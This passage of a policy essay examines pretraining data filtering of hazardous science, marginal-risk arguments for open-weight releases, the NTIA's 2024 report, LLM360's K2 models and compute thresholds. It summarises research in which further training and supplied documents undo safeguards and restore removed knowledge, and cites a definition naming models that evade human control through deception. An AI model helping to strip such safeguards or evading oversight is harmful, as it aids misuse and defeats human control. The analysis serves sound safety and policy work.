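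The filtered models scored no better than chance when they could not compare the options, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection from those later methods, but it didn't affect the filtered models.

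The results have important limits:

- The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the team tested only one subject, with multiple-choice questions.
- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents.
- Ten thousand steps is not many. Anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost.
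- Filtering doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because these come from a small share of the documents. The earlier experiments with 4chan text on OLMo fit this explanation, since models that had seen more toxic text became better at recognising it.

LLM360 doesn't appear to have filtered hazardous science out of its training data. It did no filtering of its own for Amber. For K2-V2's main web dataset, the K2 Team lists steps that remove unwanted sites, low-quality text, duplicates and personal information, but none that remove hazardous science. The team also added large collections of scientific papers to give the model expert-level knowledge, and a filter would have to separate the dangerous part of that knowledge from the rest.

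LLM360's commitment to publishing data could also make hazardous documents easier to find. If it published both an unfiltered collection and the filtering code, anyone could run the code and keep the documents it rejected. O'Brien and colleagues think that high-quality hazardous data may be the main thing a malicious user lacks. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they are only a harmless stand-in for hazardous material.

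Publishing the unfiltered data would therefore weaken the safeguard, though it's hard to say by how much. If the documents rejected in O'Brien and colleagues' strictest version were of average length, they would contain roughly 42 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as the team used in its attacks. Much of that would be ordinary biology, and most of it is presumably on the public web already. The team was not entirely consistent, since it withheld its "dataset of filtered pretraining data" as a precaution but published the filtering code and linked to its training mixes. If those are the unfiltered mixes, readers could probably reconstruct much of what the filter removed.

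LLM360 could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the text that a model trained on. Its 2023 definition asks for the exact pre-training data, which would not include rejected documents. Outsiders could then search the published text for hazardous material that the filter had missed. They can't do this for the closed and open-weight developers who say they filter. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of those developers has explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders couldn't check whether LLM360 had removed too much useful biology, but that seems an acceptable drawback. Filtering would help only with future models, because it has to happen before pre-training and LLM360 can't recall the models it has already released.

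## Whether a release adds risk, and how the NTIA judged it

LLM360 defended the release of K2-65B by comparing it with models that anyone could already download. This is an argument about marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines as how much risk a release adds, given what people could already do with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper came out while the US government was consulting the public on open weights, and the government's report quotes its definition.

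### How to measure added risk

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises their method in six steps. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords, can serve as an example:

1. Specify the threat. A small gang uses a downloaded model to write a personal email to every employee of a company.
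2. Estimate the risk without open models. The gang could write the emails by hand or use a closed chatbot.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and login codes sent to a phone.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk. Researchers could compare how many people fall for emails written with and without the model.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Better filters might stop the extra emails.
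6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. The result might not hold for next year's model.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, and found that most earlier studies had not measured marginal risk clearly. This does not mean the risk is low, though the team did judge it low in some cases, such as automated searches for software flaws. They made that judgment in early 2024 and expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

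One objection to the method is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten releases cuts the time a novice needs for some dangerous task by 5%, compared with the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the ten releases cut the time by about 40%, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

The objection hardly applies to K2-65B, because a model weaker than the best one available doesn't make anything newly possible. It matters for developers whose models are close to the best. But if one of the ten developers withheld its model, the other nine would still cut the time by 37%. A fixed limit for all developers would address this better than a new comparison at each release.

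### What the government asked

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for a public consultation and policy recommendations. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was responsible for both.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the text itself, without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many fields. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if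 its developer had added safeguards.

The NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the order's definition of dual-use models. That excludes Amber, CrystalCoder and the three smallest K2 Horizon models. K2-65B and its larger successors are big enough, but size alone doesn't meet the definition.

NTIA published its request for public comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with replies due by 27 March. Its nine groups of questions covered risks, benefits, competition, licences and possible rules. Several questions are directly relevant to LLM360's approach, including how the risks and benefits of open weights change when the training data or source code is also available, and which components outsiders need to test a model.

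### What the commenters argued

NTIA received 332 comments in its consultation. The introduction to its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, names seven organisations that had released open weights. The list includes EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, which both publish fully open models, but not LLM360. LLM360's argument relates to the consultation, but LLM360 is not known to have taken part.

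Supporters of open release stressed the lack of evidence of harm. The software company Databricks wrote that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks, even for the most capable models. GitHub, which hosts software projects, argued that the evidence did not justify restrictions and wanted the NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with dangerous information already in books and on the web. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing model weights as speech, as some courts have held for open-source software.

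Others stressed that developers keep little control over a model after releasing it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed to Evo, a model that works with DNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". The case shows how quickly people can extend a model, but it isn't evidence of harm, because these viruses aren't known to cause disease.

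OpenAI said that keeping its models closed had helped it disrupt state-linked groups using ChatGPT in cyber operations. NTIA noted that this example also supports the case for open models, since those groups had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, put the gap between GPT-3.5 and an open rival, Llama 2 70B, at about eight months. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

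Most commenters accepted marginal risk as the right measure but differed over what to do when nobody has measured it well. GitHub treated missing evidence as a reason not to restrict releases, whereas under the argument from irreversibility, missing evidence about an extreme danger is a reason for the developer to wait.

### What NTIA concluded

NTIA set three conditions for a marginal risk or benefit:

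- It is greater when the weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models or other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public. This condition matters mainly for deciding whether to restrict weights, because a restriction can't recall the older models.

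The last condition is close to LLM360's defence of K2-65B. But the NTIA warned against treating the existence of equally unsafe systems as a reason to release another. It used marginal risk to avoid setting stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. A developer that uses the same comparison to declare its own model safe is drawing a stronger conclusion from it.

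NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply accepting and promoting them. It chose monitoring. The evidence, it found, was not enough to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government take three steps:

1. Collect evidence, through research, audits and tests of leading closed models, whose abilities often appear in open models later.
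2. Evaluate the evidence against thresholds set in advance for each risk.
3. Act when the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits, by restricting access to some models or by other means.

An appendix gives the example of a model that enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. In that case, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. Such thresholds also answer the objection about small additions, because they don't change each time a developer releases a slightly better model.

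NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was public. It hoped to use the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a new ability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. If the runway is eight months, officials have eight months to test the closed model, agree on a response and put it into force. NTIA also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

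The NTIA's findings on particular dangers are out of date. In July 2024 it wrote that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet. Less than a year later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that one of its closed models gave such help.

### How NTIA treated data, code and checkpoints

The NTIA's conclusions concern weights, but it defines weights to include those from intermediate checkpoints. A rule on open weights that used this definition could therefore cover all 380 K2 Horizon checkpoints, not just the six finished models.

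The NTIA largely agreed with LLM360 about the benefits of releasing components other than weights. It called weights, along with data and source code, "a critical piece of any accountability regime". It thought auditors need the weights for most useful tests, but that weights alone are not enough for the most thorough ones. It also warned that open weights may do less for research when scientists lack training data and computing power. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplifies a bias in that data.

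The NTIA said less about the risks of these components, although it had asked about them. It noted that rival countries could learn about training techniques from open models, and that other laboratories had already built models with Llama 2's architecture and training process. It listed limiting access to datasets about dangerous weapons as a possible safeguard. It also listed the difficulty of reproducing a model's training data as one factor to consider when setting thresholds. Publishing the data removes most of that difficulty, so it could bring a model closer to a threshold even though it also helps auditors.

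### Whether LLM360's releases add risk

The claim that releasing K2-65B's final weights added no risk is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues gave little argument for it. They named no threat, considered no defences and offered no evidence about misuse. They relied on Llama 3's better general performance, which is only a rough guide because a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one field. K2-65B was roughly level with Llama 2 70B on standard tests but beat it on two medical ones.

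K2 Horizon is a harder case because its performance is much closer to that of the leading models. The K2 Team compares its 375B model with four recent open-weight models: Inkling, GLM-5.2, Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax M3. The team reports that it ranks first or second on most tests of coding and of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It leads on two tests, one of using software tools and one of understanding large programs without internet access.

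Even so, *K2-Horizon* gives good grounds for thinking that stronger open models exist. These are its scores for the flagship, two other open-weight models and the closed model Claude Sonnet 5:

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (open) | Qwen3.8 27B (open) | Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 80.5 |
| Banking customer service (τ³-Banking) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 37.3 |
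| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 53.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 16.9 |

The K2 Team compares Qwen3.8 27B only with its own 32B model, but Qwen3.8 27B beats the team's 375B flagship on four of these five tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. Someone looking for the most capable open model to misuse would have little reason to choose K2 Horizon.

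Kimi K3, which the K2 Team also calls a frontier model, is missing from the main comparison of abilities. In the safety tests, it completed 89.5% of 57 harmless agent tasks, against 86.0% for K2 Horizon, but that difference of two tasks is too small to rank the models. K2 Horizon is more clearly behind Claude Fable 5, a closed frontier model, which passed 80.4% of the terminal tasks and needed fewer than half as many turns as K2 Horizon.

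The smaller models weaken the claim that the release adds no risk. K2 Horizon 7B solved 72.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the best of three similar-sized open models solved 50.8%. The 3.7B model solved 65.6%, against 41.2% for the best of four open models close to its own size. Both run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody else can monitor what a user does. Larger open models can do more, but they need better machines or a rented server. If K2 Horizon's weights add risk, it may be by making existing abilities available on cheaper computers. NTIA's size limit would exclude these two models.

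None of these tests measures whether a model helps someone commit a specific crime, and the team left weapons-related abilities out of its safety evaluation. Given the scores, the flagship's weights are unlikely to add a large risk, but the scores can't show that they add none. Another developer could also now argue that its own release is harmless because K2 Horizon already exists, just as LLM360 cited Llama 3.

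The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't work for the data, code and checkpoints. LLM360 says its releases are valuable because developers of capable models rarely publish these materials. It can't also say that they add no risk because others have already published the same things. It would have to show that they give little help to people who want to cause harm. That is plausible for most of the materials, but LLM360 hasn't argued it in detail.

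### Training compute as a warning sign

The executive order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. K2 Horizon's 375B and 36B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N is much smaller than their total number of parameters.

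| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 5.1 × 10²² | 0.05% |
| K2-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| K2 Horizon 36B | 4.7 billion | 23.9 trillion | 6.7 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.9 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
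| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2% |

The K2 Horizon figures include mid-training, and the K2-V2 figure covers pre-training only. All the models are far below the threshold.

The same figures show that compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. The 36B model took about a seventh as much compute to train as the 32B model, on the same data, yet scored within a few points of it on every test. The 375B model took about half as much as the 32B model and did better on the terminal tasks (70.2 against 62.6) and on graduate-level science (87.3 against 82.8), though some of that may come from differences in post-training. The NTIA made a similar point with Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests. It recommended using compute only as a first step in choosing which models to examine more closely.

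The formula also leaves out work done before training. About ten trillion tokens of K2 Horizon's pre-training text are synthetic, and the estimate doesn't include the computation used to generate them. A developer can therefore train a stronger model without coming closer to the threshold.

### Policy since the report

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that favoured open models more strongly than NTIA had. It called on the government to encourage open-source and open-weight AI, partly so that American models would become global standards, and left decisions about release to developers. It also called on the government to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, which keeps part of NTIA's idea of monitoring.

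The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open-source models. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open licence, with its weights and basic information about its architecture and use, is excused from some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimates above, K2-V2 and K2 Horizon 32B each used about half that amount.

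LLM360's models should therefore qualify for the exemption, but so should models whose developers keep the training data private. LLM360 gets no additional benefit under the exemption for publishing its data, checkpoints and code.
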